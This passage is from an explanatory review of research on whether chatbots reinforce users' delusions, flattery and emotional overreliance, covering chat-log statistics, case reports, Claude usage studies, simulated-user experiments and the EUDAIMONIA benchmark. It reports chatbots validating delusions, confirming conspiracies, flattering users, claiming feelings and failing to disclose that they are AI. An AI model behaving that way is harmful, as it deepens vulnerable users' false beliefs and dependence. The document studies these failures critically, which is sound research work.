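| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
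| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

### When the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's

Users have a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot has a weaker effect on users that lasts longer. The two are equal after t turns, where:

5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

t = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

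From the third turn onwards, a delusional message from the chatbot influences the user more than one from the user influences the chatbot. But both effects are small by then. At the point where they are equal, a delusional message from either one raises the odds of a delusional message from the other by only about 18%. Each message from a user had more influence in total than each message from the chatbot. Summed over all the turns that follow it, one delusional message from a user raises the chatbot's log-odds by 1.6, while one from the chatbot raises the user's by 0.9.

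The chatbot made up for this by sending more delusional messages, 59,822 compared with 27,677 from users. Averaged over the logs, its influence added 0.38 to users' log-odds, and users' influence added 0.24 to the chatbot's. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest, at 1.09. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has given it a push.

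For an average participant in a conversation with no delusional messages so far, one delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance that their next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. The strength of this effect varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.62 around the average of 1.25. Some users therefore seem to have been affected about twice as much as the average and others hardly at all, but 19 people are too few to show why.

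### Prediction and causation

To test whether users act alone, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the labels that occurred. The full model fit better, with a log-likelihood of −128,698.67 against −130,192.91 for the reduced one. Twice the difference is 2,988.49. If the pathway had no effect, this figure would exceed 8 less than one time in twenty.

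The chatbot's messages, then, clearly help to predict the user's, but only a little. Averaged over the roughly 181,000 user messages in the logs, the full model makes each observed label less than 1% more probable. Such a small improvement can be clear because the dataset is so large.

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. This test is stricter than plain correlation and reflects the fact that a cause must come before its effect, but it doesn't establish causation. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms because low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, even though changing the barometer's reading would not prevent a storm.

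For delusions, a manic episode could have the same role as the air pressure. The chatbot can't observe the mania, but it responds to everything the user writes, including the pace, the excitement and the choice of subject. The statistical model uses only a yes-or-no label for each message, so a delusional reply can contain information about the user's state that the label on the user's own message leaves out.

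Suppose 60% of a woman's messages are delusional in a manic week and 5% in an ordinary week. Her chatbot responds to her mood, endorsing delusions in 50% of its replies in the manic week and 5% in the ordinary one, but nothing it writes affects her. If she sends the same number of messages each week and we pool the two weeks, we can count how often a delusional message follows one that was not delusional. This happens 49% of the time when the chatbot's reply in between endorsed a delusion, and 15% of the time when it didn't. Her mood accounts for the whole difference, but the chatbot appears to have tripled the rate.

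Including more of her earlier messages would narrow the gap, because a run of delusional ones indicates a manic week. Mehta and colleagues do include earlier messages, but in their model the influence of a user's own messages halves every 2.4 turns, so evidence of a manic week soon fades. They also include a usual level of delusional messages for each participant, which accounts for lasting differences between people but not for a temporary episode.

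Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A model fitted to his messages might well indicate that the chatbot Granger-caused his delusions, because it could not account for the drug.

The coding model may also miss a user's hint at a delusion and then label the chatbot's plainer restatement, making the chatbot appear to have introduced a belief the user already had. Because the model was also shown the three preceding messages, it may label a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional after a strange reply but not after a sensible one. Some of the measured dependence between user and chatbot messages would then come from the labeling method.

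Other features of the analysis could hide real influence. It treats each conversation separately, so if a chatbot encourages a belief on Monday, the analysis misses any effect on Tuesday's conversation. It ignores flattery that stops short of endorsing a delusion. It also doesn't distinguish replies that firmly correct the user from replies about unrelated subjects, so it can't show whether correction helps.

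Researchers could test part of the result with an experiment that puts no one at risk. They could take real logs, replace the chatbot's earlier delusional replies with sober ones, leave the user's messages alone, and have the model write the next reply. If the new reply is more sensible, the chatbot's earlier replies were helping to keep the delusion going. They could test the pathway from user to chatbot the same way, by editing the user's messages. But this method can't test the two pathways that end with the user, including the one people most want to know about, the chatbot's influence on users.

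### Everyone in the logs had been harmed

Participants in both studies volunteered because they or their families believed a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. This was reasonable for studying what happens in such cases, but it means the sample couldn't include people who received the same flattery and remained well.

These logs come only from people who developed delusions, so the rates in them can't show which chatbot behaviors are dangerous. Chatbots praised or encouraged users in 65% of their messages, but they may do so just as often with people who come to no harm. Checking this would require logs from ordinary users.

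Selection can also distort the estimates of influence. If a chatbot talks someone out of a strange idea, no delusion develops and the researchers never see the log. They see the conversations in which the user and the chatbot reinforced each other's ideas, so a feedback loop may look stronger in the sample than it is among users in general. Because Mehta and colleagues studied the same 19 people, their results do not independently confirm the first study.

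### Whether chatbots cause delusions or only give them a theme

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires attached to the bed. The review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes more recent patients who had the impression that their smartphones were reading their thoughts. Psychiatrists don't conclude that smartphones cause psychosis. On this view, a person who is becoming psychotic will build a delusion out of whatever is around, which now includes chatbots.

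In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) consider this possibility, that the chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal", but do not fully accept it. Their patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD who had never been psychotic. She was taking a prescription stimulant and had missed a night's sleep on call when she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that it couldn't replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

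Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions in a week. Three months later she had stopped the medication, gone back to the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her belief that she was in touch with her brother returned anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

This is close to a comparison of two models in one person, and the second episode suggests that poor sleep, the stimulant and the lack of medication could be enough to cause an episode without an encouraging chatbot. But it doesn't rule out a role for the first chatbot, because a first psychotic episode may make a second more likely, and the belief that came back was the one GPT-4o had helped her develop. Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in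 the first episode. That episode may have resulted from an interaction between her state and the chatbot's replies.

The comparison with older technology is weakest here because a television can't agree with a viewer who thinks the newsreader is talking about him. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that a chatbot may help construct a delusion because it copies the user's language, produces material tailored to that user and approves ideas without testing them against reality. The logs show that chatbots did all of these things, but not that the delusions would have been milder without that behavior.

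Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. Participants often started with practical tasks such as creative work and only later came to believe that the chatbot was alive. This suggests that they didn't arrive with a fully formed delusion, which we would expect to appear in the first conversations. But a psychosis that was developing anyway could follow the same course, and several of the nine had been losing sleep.

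Like Treuer and Incze, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on Ms. A's case report, thinks heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, though the showers don't cause the mania. He also thinks a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner, but is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability.

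A chatbot could supply only the theme of a delusion, worsen or hasten an episode that was already coming, or cause one in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Much of the dispute comes from treating these three claims as one. The first is hardly in doubt. The logs give some support to the second and very little to the third, because they contain so little information about participants' mental health before they started using chatbots.

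In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have worsened. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

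Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly and 29% of those whose delusions featured AI but who had no recorded chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. Alternatively, clinicians may look harder for an outside cause when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. With a patient who has had schizophrenia for ten years, they already have an explanation and may not ask about chatbots.

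The 28 cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if somebody mentioned it. If chatbots only supplied the themes of delusions, their spread would change what delusions are about but not how many people have them. A rise in first episodes would count against that view, but a rise of so few cases would be very hard to detect.

Sarma and his colleagues are inviting psychiatric patients at UCSF to share their chat logs, and will compare them with what they know about each patient's mental health. That could supply the measurement missing from the 19 logs. If a patient's records show that her sleep and mood changed three days before the chatbot first endorsed her delusion, the chatbot didn't start the episode, though it may have made it worse.

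## Comparing chatbots' replies in ordinary chat logs

Other researchers have studied ordinary conversations, which the delusion logs left out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. As in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, the researchers used software to read the conversations, so no person saw them.

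### Rating the user and the risk separately

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They separately rated four "amplifying factors" on the user's side, which they expected to make such harm more likely. A small model first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on every item, from none to severe.

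| Item | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Risk of distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Risk of distorted values | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the chatbot |
| Risk of distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the chatbot as a supreme authority |
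| Attachment | The user's sense of self is bound up with the chatbot |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without the chatbot |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger |

The scheme doesn't fully separate the model's behavior from the user's. Only the first of the three risks mainly describes what the chatbot does, while the other two depend heavily on what the user asks for. Someone who asks eight times which car to buy can get a mild rating for distorted values even if the chatbot responds appropriately.

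The four factors also don't purely measure users' dispositions, because the classifier is given only one conversation. A user who writes "you understand me better than anyone" may have arrived with that feeling, or may have just spent two hours with a chatbot that encouraged it. Vulnerability is the factor most likely to originate outside the conversation, because it can come from events the chatbot didn't cause, such as a bereavement.

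### How common the risks were

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports a severe risk of distorted actions in one in 6,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

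Risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The severe rates are uncertain because they are so low. Only about 1,100 conversations got the severe rating for beliefs. If the classifier mistakenly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, nearly all of the 1,100 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations, which is too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Most of the errors they found were small, though, since the classifier matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

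In a few conversations, the user seemed to have already been harmed. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships over conspiracies that Claude had confirmed. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

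### Why risk rose with vulnerability and attachment

The more severe any of the four factors was, the more often a conversation carried at least a moderate risk, with few exceptions. Among conversations with at least that level of risk, signs of actual harm were also more common when each factor was more severe, especially for authority projection and attachment.

Part of this link comes from overlapping definitions. "You know better than me" is an example of authority projection, and "I trust your judgment more than mine" is an example of a severe risk of distorted values. One sentence from a user could therefore raise both ratings, whatever Claude wrote in reply.

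A chatbot also has more opportunity to confirm a delusion when a user fears that her neighbours are spying on her than when she asks for a spreadsheet formula. Vulnerable users could have risky conversations more often because they raise such fears more often, even if Claude responded to those fears in the same way for everyone. The link between vulnerability and risky conversations is still useful for deciding which conversations to monitor, but it doesn't show that vulnerable people are easier to mislead.

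### Users who ask for validation

The false beliefs rarely came from Claude. In conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorted beliefs, users most commonly asked for validation, got it and built on it. Most of these conversations escalated. In conversations that put users' values at risk, nearly all users had asked for a moral verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and few disputed the answer.

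The users may not be solely responsible, because a chatbot asked "am I crazy?" can either confirm the user's suspicion or suggest a way to check it. Claude complied in most of the conversations in this group, so people who asked the same question and got a sober answer are largely missing. To judge the model's part, we need to know what share of such requests it goes along with.

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average for all three kinds of risk. It was also above average when a user had adopted a false belief, but below average when a user showed signs of having acted against their own values, which suggests that people don't object to distortions they haven't noticed.

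These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments also found a preference for flattery, which makes it more likely that the preference in these ratings is real.

Training a model on such ratings could make it worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a risky reply, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were about as risky as the average answer, so selecting with this preference model neither encouraged nor corrected the behaviour.

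### Why the rise can't be blamed on a new model

The rated interactions run from late 2024 to late 2025. Over that time, the share with at least moderate risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues write that their data don't support blaming any particular version.

The increase continued over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations even if nothing about them has changed.

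Personal topics became more common, but the risk also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The new models may well have contributed. To find out, Anthropic would have had to randomly assign users to the old and new versions.

The December sample doesn't settle the matter either, because the published rates combine the three models that handled about 97% of those conversations. Outsiders can't easily separate the figures by model. Anthropic acknowledges that labs' published analyses often address questions the labs chose, and in 2026 it let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data.

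### Adjusting for the mix of messages

Comparing rates within a topic is a simple way to allow for changes in what people talk about. The same method can be used to compare two products with different users. For example, researchers could sort users' messages into vulnerable ones and all others, then compare how often two companion apps agree with users within each group.

| Invented example | App A | App B |
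|---|---|---|
| Agrees with vulnerable messages | 40% | 60% |
| Agrees with other messages | 10% | 20% |
| Share of messages that are vulnerable | 50% | 10% |
| Raw rate of agreement | 25% | 24% |
| Rate if 30% of messages were vulnerable | 19% | 32% |

The raw rates are almost equal, although App B agrees more often with both kinds of message. App A's rate is as high as it is only because so many of its users' messages are vulnerable. The adjustment gives both apps the same mix:

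App A: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

App B: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The size of the gap depends on the chosen share of vulnerable messages. It is 13 points at 30%, but would be 11 at 10% and 15 at 50%. App B scores higher with any mix because it agrees more with both kinds of message. If it agreed more with vulnerable messages and less with the rest, the order could depend on the mix, and it would be better to report the two rates separately.

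### Estimating a response policy

Each app's first two figures in the table show how it replies to each kind of message, so they make up a very small response policy. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, estimated a fuller one for GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika from about 47,000 turns of conversation. They sorted users' messages into five kinds:

- distress with an outside cause, such as a death or a quarrel
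- distress from within, such as hopelessness or guilt
- requests for help with a personal problem
- statements of belief about the world
- everything else, including small talk

They sorted replies into seven kinds: pushback (which here includes setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere), expressions of care, advice, follow-up questions, validation of feelings, agreement with a belief, and other.

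Counting replies would give a rough policy. Chu and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system rewards and lets it find behaviour that earns them. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and works out which rewards would produce it, much as we might infer from a commuter's long detour that she hates traffic. It has five steps:

1. Count how often each kind of user message follows each combination of message and reply.
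2. Give each of the 35 combinations of message and reply a provisional reward.
3. Calculate a value, Q, for each combination. Q is the immediate reward plus the rewards expected from later turns, with distant turns counting for less.
4. Turn the values into probabilities, so that replies with a higher Q are more likely.
5. Compare these probabilities with the logs, and adjust the rewards until the two match as closely as possible.

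The formula for the fourth step is:

probability of a reply = e^Q for that reply ÷ sum of e^Q for all seven replies

If a follow-up question has a Q of 2 and advice has a Q of 1, the chatbot asks a follow-up question about 2.7 times (e² ÷ e¹) as often as it gives advice.

The rewards are numbers that reproduce a chatbot's behaviour, and they don't show what the company trained it to do. The method predicted replies about as well as counting where data were plentiful. It was better for rare combinations, because counting gives zero probability to any reply that never appeared in a small sample. Readers can therefore treat the estimated policies as smoothed frequency tables.

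### How the three chatbots differed

The chatbots differed most when users expressed distress that came from within. GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply. It validated feelings 11 points more often than GPT-4.1, but it also left the distress unaddressed 17 points more often. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. When users asked for help, all three usually gave advice, and no difference between them was statistically significant.

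Comparing replies to the same kind of message removes the problem in the invented example, where one app received more vulnerable messages, but messages within a category can still differ. For example, "I feel a bit low" and "I don't see a future" both count as distress from within, but a good chatbot would respond to them differently.

The conversations also came from different settings. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked to the model every week for four weeks. The model had a memory and minimal instructions. Character.AI and Replika users donated their conversations and could choose what to share. The Character.AI chats involved 112 characters whose instructions the researchers couldn't see, which may be why that platform seemed to have no consistent style. Over half of all turns came from only 47 Replika conversations, a few of them extremely long. Chu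 and colleagues therefore describe the results as differences between datasets and settings, and don't attribute them to the platforms alone.

Labelling adds more uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the messages, identified only about a third of the replies that the researchers classed as pushback, so the true rates of pushback are probably higher than the estimates.

### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

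Chu and colleagues used the four-week study to test whether one chatbot, GPT-4.1, responds differently as people keep using it. The probability that it asked a follow-up question fell by 6.5 percentage points a week after distress with an outside cause and by 8.3 points after distress from within. After distress from within, replies in the pushback category rose by 3.7 points a week. Across all the conversations, most of the growth in that category came from setting boundaries and referring people elsewhere, and only 8% came from challenging what people had written.

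Users sent about the same proportions of each kind of message throughout, so a change in the mix doesn't explain the decline in follow-up questions. Follow-up questions fell by 6.2 points over all messages, and by 6.3 points when the researchers held the mix at its first-week level. A simpler analysis of counts confirmed the decline for distress with an outside cause, but for distress from within it showed a smaller decline that wasn't statistically significant.

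Chu and colleagues interpret the change as gradual disengagement. A more innocent explanation is possible, since a chatbot with memory already has many of the answers by the fourth week, and someone who has explained her divorce three times may be glad not to explain it again. A comparison group without memory would have helped to test this. If OpenAI did not change the model during those weeks, the change must have come from the accumulated conversations, the kind of mutual adaptation Fabes and colleagues describe.

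The replies also seemed to vary with the user. When users expressed distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 points less often if they had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness. When the distress came from within, Replika asked such users follow-up questions 26 points more often. The chatbots presumably had no access to the questionnaires, so if these differences are real, they came from something in the users' messages that the five categories miss. Chu and colleagues treat both results as exploratory. Only five of their comparisons between groups passed the strictest statistical test, and all five compared types of conversation rather than types of people.

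When the researchers also included the chatbot's own previous reply in the prediction, accuracy rose by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the platform. This fits the delusion logs, in which a chatbot's earlier messages were the strongest influence on its later ones. A policy based only on the latest message is therefore incomplete.

### Signs of overreliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, focused on users. They listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide how to feel about something, and distinguished these from 35 kinds of harm. Human coders looked for both in 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations. The conversations came from the same donation study as the chats from those platforms that Chu and colleagues studied, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

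At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm appeared in 10.5%. The first figure is not a rate of overreliance, because the two most common behaviours were confiding about one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion, which Nguyen and colleagues don't consider harmful in themselves. The behaviours were very unevenly spread, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages that showed any.

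Separating behaviour from harm improves on scales that combine them, but the two lists still overlap. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, and the two often appeared together, as we would expect of near-synonyms. Nguyen and colleagues make no causal claim.

They also tested whether language models could detect the behaviours, and got satisfactory results for 12 of the 14. One message in five showed the behaviour in the test, but far fewer do in real conversations. For instance, users let the chatbot judge their feelings in about 0.7% of their messages. If a detector found 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, 92% of the messages it flagged in the test would be true cases, compared with only 24% at the 0.7% rate.

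The 14 behaviours are things users did, but the chatbot may have prompted them. One woman told her companion that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back, just after it had sent her a message expressing care and promising to keep her updated. The researchers didn't code the chatbots' replies, so their counts don't measure how often such messages preceded the behaviours.

### When adjustment hides the model's effect

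If a chatbot's replies influence what users write next, adjusting for users' messages can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. In the invented example, half of the messages to App A were vulnerable, compared with a tenth for App B. Suppose the two apps began with similar users and a tenth of the messages to each were vulnerable, but App A's replies then led people to dwell on their troubles until the share reached half.

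Out of every 1,000 messages, App A now agrees with 200 vulnerable ones (40% of 500) and App B with 60 (60% of 100). The adjusted rates of 19% and 32% make App A look safer because the adjustment treats the extra distress as something its users brought with them. That would be right if App A had simply attracted more troubled people, but the logs could look the same whether it attracted them or caused their distress.

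The four-week study shows no sign of this problem, since the mix of messages to GPT-4.1 stayed stable. People may still have disclosed more within each category. For the donated Replika and Character.AI chats, nobody measured users' distress before they first used the app. Adjusting for the four factors in the Claude study would carry the same risk.

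## Simulated users and tests of models before release

Simulated users are played by language models, and researchers set how lonely or distressed each one is before the first message. This supplies the main information missing from chat logs. Researchers can also test the same simulated user with two chatbots without the first conversation affecting the second, and can pair a simulated suicidal user with a chatbot instructed not to suggest professional help.

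In these simulations, an artificial user usually talks to a chatbot that real people use. The simulations should therefore be better evidence of how a chatbot treats its users than of how users react to it.

### Thirteen traits and three styles

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. They told each simulated user to act as an ordinary person with a particular reason for chatting, and usually added a few sentences describing one of 13 traits. The description of attachment anxiety, for example, included a fear of abandonment and a habit of looking for reassurance. The topics came from 100 opening messages that Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had collected for *EUDAIMONIA*, a test of whether chatbots encourage intimacy and dependence.

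Each assistant was neutral, sycophantic or "prosocial". The prosocial ones directed users towards the people and resources in their own lives. Half of the assistants also had a memory containing five facts about the user.

Yan and colleagues measured how often each side's messages attributed a mind to the assistant. A user's message counted if the user asked for the assistant's opinion or confided in it as a listener ("I haven't told anyone this"). An assistant's message counted if it presented the assistant as thinking or feeling. They used 1,560 conversations to develop an automatic classifier and based their results on the other 21,840. In those, 34% of users' messages met this test. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points, comparing each trait with a user who had no added trait and each style with the neutral assistant.

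| What changed | User attributes a mind to the assistant | Assistant attributes a mind to itself |
|---|---|---|
| User: attachment anxiety | +13.4 | +4.4 |
| User: extraversion | +12.1 | +4.0 (not significant) |
| User: unmet wish for company | +10.2 | +4.9 |
| User: trust in AI | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Assistant: sycophantic | +1.0 (not significant) | +15.2 |
| Assistant: prosocial | 0.0 (not significant) | −8.6 |
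| Assistant: memory | +3.2 | +1.8 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 traits made users attribute a mind to the assistant more often. They included the wish for company and the need to understand one's surroundings, as the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism predicts. Sycophantic instructions made assistants present themselves as having a mind much more often, but users did not attribute one to them more often.

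Sycophancy also didn't have a larger effect on the users who should have been most receptive to it. For the four traits that Yan and colleagues had expected to matter most, the average interaction effect with sycophancy was −0.3 points (confidence interval −2.2 to 1.7). The UK trial would probably have missed an interaction several times that size. Simulated conversations are cheap enough to run in the thousands, so they can give very precise estimates, but running more of them doesn't correct for differences between simulated users and people.

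### Why simulation may exaggerate the user's part

The study's design favours the conclusion its results suggest, that anthropomorphism comes almost entirely from the user. A simulated user told to seek reassurance will ask the assistant what it thinks, and that question counts as attributing a mind. When Yan and colleagues counted only messages without such requests, the effect of attachment anxiety fell by half, to 6.5 points. The simulated users had no comparable instruction to warm to a warm assistant, so that response would have had to come from the model playing the user. In people, it may come from a need for company or a social habit.

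Yan and colleagues also cite a study in which Cohen and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with simulated users and with people. The AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. If the same is true here, the simulation overstates the effect of disposition and understates the effect of the model. The UK trial also suggests this, since its relationship-seeking versions made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

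Yan and colleagues tested six traits further by writing opposite descriptions. Low extraversion reduced attribution of a mind by 10.1 points, as expected. But users with little experience of AI and users with a lot of it both attributed a mind more often than the ordinary user did, by 4.9 and 3.6 points respectively. When one of the models played the user, describing the user as having many close friends raised attribution by 11.2 points, mainly because the simulated user kept repeating words from its description. Neutral descriptions, such as one about hair colour and a wristwatch, had almost no effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain these changes. Part of a trait's effect may come from mentioning its subject.

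The effect of memory also came partly from the simulation itself. The assistant had facts about the user, but the simulated user had no record of an earlier conversation. Some simulated users asked how the assistant knew where they worked, and the classifier counted the question as attributing knowledge to the assistant. Without those messages, the effect of memory fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points.

The results for the assistants are more useful, because a developer could learn from them that the same instruction is much riskier with one model than with another. The large average effect of sycophantic instructions came mostly from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which presented itself as having a mind 35.2 points more often with those instructions than without them. For the other three assistants, the increase was between 5 and 7 points.

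The assistants also responded to traits they had no direct information about. They claimed to have a mind more often when the user was anxious about attachment or wanted company, presumably because such users wrote differently. An assistant was 10.9 points more likely to attribute a mind to itself just after the user had attributed one to it, while the reverse effect was only 2.1 points. Some of this difference is ordinary question and answer, because a chatbot asked for its opinion tends to reply "I think". But the pattern resembles the one in the delusion logs, where users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them.

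### The choice of model to play the user

Four different models played the user, and the results depended heavily on which one did.

| Model playing the user | User messages attributing a mind | Effect of attachment anxiety | Effect of the assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 17.8% | +8.7 | +3.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3% | +1.6 | +9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.2% | +24.0 | +1.0 |
| OSim-8B | 52.9% | +18.2 | 0.0 |

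A researcher who used only GPT-6.1 Sol to simulate users would have concluded that memory encourages people to see a mind in a chatbot and that attachment anxiety hardly matters. One who used only Claude Haiku 5.5 would have concluded the reverse. Changing the model that played the assistant made little difference by comparison, and the overall rate stayed between 32.2% and 35.4%.

Longer messages leave more room to attribute a mind, and the typical message ranged from 56 words with GPT-6-luna to 183 with OSim-8B. Length may explain much of the difference in the overall rates, but it doesn't explain the differences in the effect of attachment anxiety. When Yan and colleagues adjusted for length, that effect was still 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and zero for GPT-6.1 Sol.

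The 13.4-point figure is therefore an average over four simulators that disagree, and a different four could give a quite different average. OSim-8B is the only one trained specifically to imitate human behaviour, but its 52.9% is not necessarily the most realistic figure. Yan and colleagues did not run the experiment with people, and they present their results as hypotheses to test in human studies.

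### Simulated users with delusional histories

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. The researchers found 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. They matched this group with people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering who posted about as much and in a similar style. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person and imitated that person in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model.

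A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for language related to delusions. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn with simulated users based on the first group and fell by slightly more than 0.01 per turn with those based on the comparison group. The pattern was much the same for all three chatbots.

Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language. Their comparison alone doesn't show that the chatbots were responsible, because every simulated user talked to one. A model playing a user, given five posts about feeling unreal and told to stay in character, might write more and more about unreality whatever replies it gets. Conversations in which the simulated users received only bland acknowledgements would have tested this.

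A second experiment comes closer to isolating the chatbot's influence. Without retraining the chatbots, the researchers gave them the score of the user's latest message before each reply so that they could adapt to the user's state. With the same kind of simulated users as before, scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The chatbots had tended to elaborate on the user's ideas when they didn't have the score, but now they were more cautious and moved towards neutral clarification or support. Their replies clearly affected what the simulated users wrote next.

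It is harder to say whether this would help a person. The classifier learned to tell posts in these forums from posts about things like cooking, so it partly measures the topic. If a chatbot persuades someone to talk about dinner instead of surveillance, the score falls even if she is still sure she is being watched. The forums also include many posts about depersonalisation, in which people feel unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling. The researchers also judged the chatbots by the same score that the chatbots received as input. In a fairer test, clinicians would rate the user's conviction without knowing which version produced each conversation.

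### EUDAIMONIA and its real opening messages

Tests that score models mostly measure propensity rather than efficacy. In EUDAIMONIA's main test, the researchers send a model 969 opening messages and score one reply to each, so nobody plays the user. Of these, 322 are real messages that people sent to ChatGPT, and 647 are versions that language models rewrote to make a bad reply more likely.

Claude Opus 4.6 then judges whether the reply breaks any rules. Under these rules, a chatbot should not claim feelings or a personal life, flatter the user, offer itself as a replacement for human company or prolong the conversation for its own sake. It should also say that it is an AI if the user seems to be treating it as a person. Claude checks each reply against the rules that the message is likely to lead a chatbot to break, for a total of 3,147 checks.

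Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, failed 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate of the 26 models. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models levelled off at around 60%. Grok-3 had failed 67.3% 19 months before Grok-4.7, so developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. But even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI.

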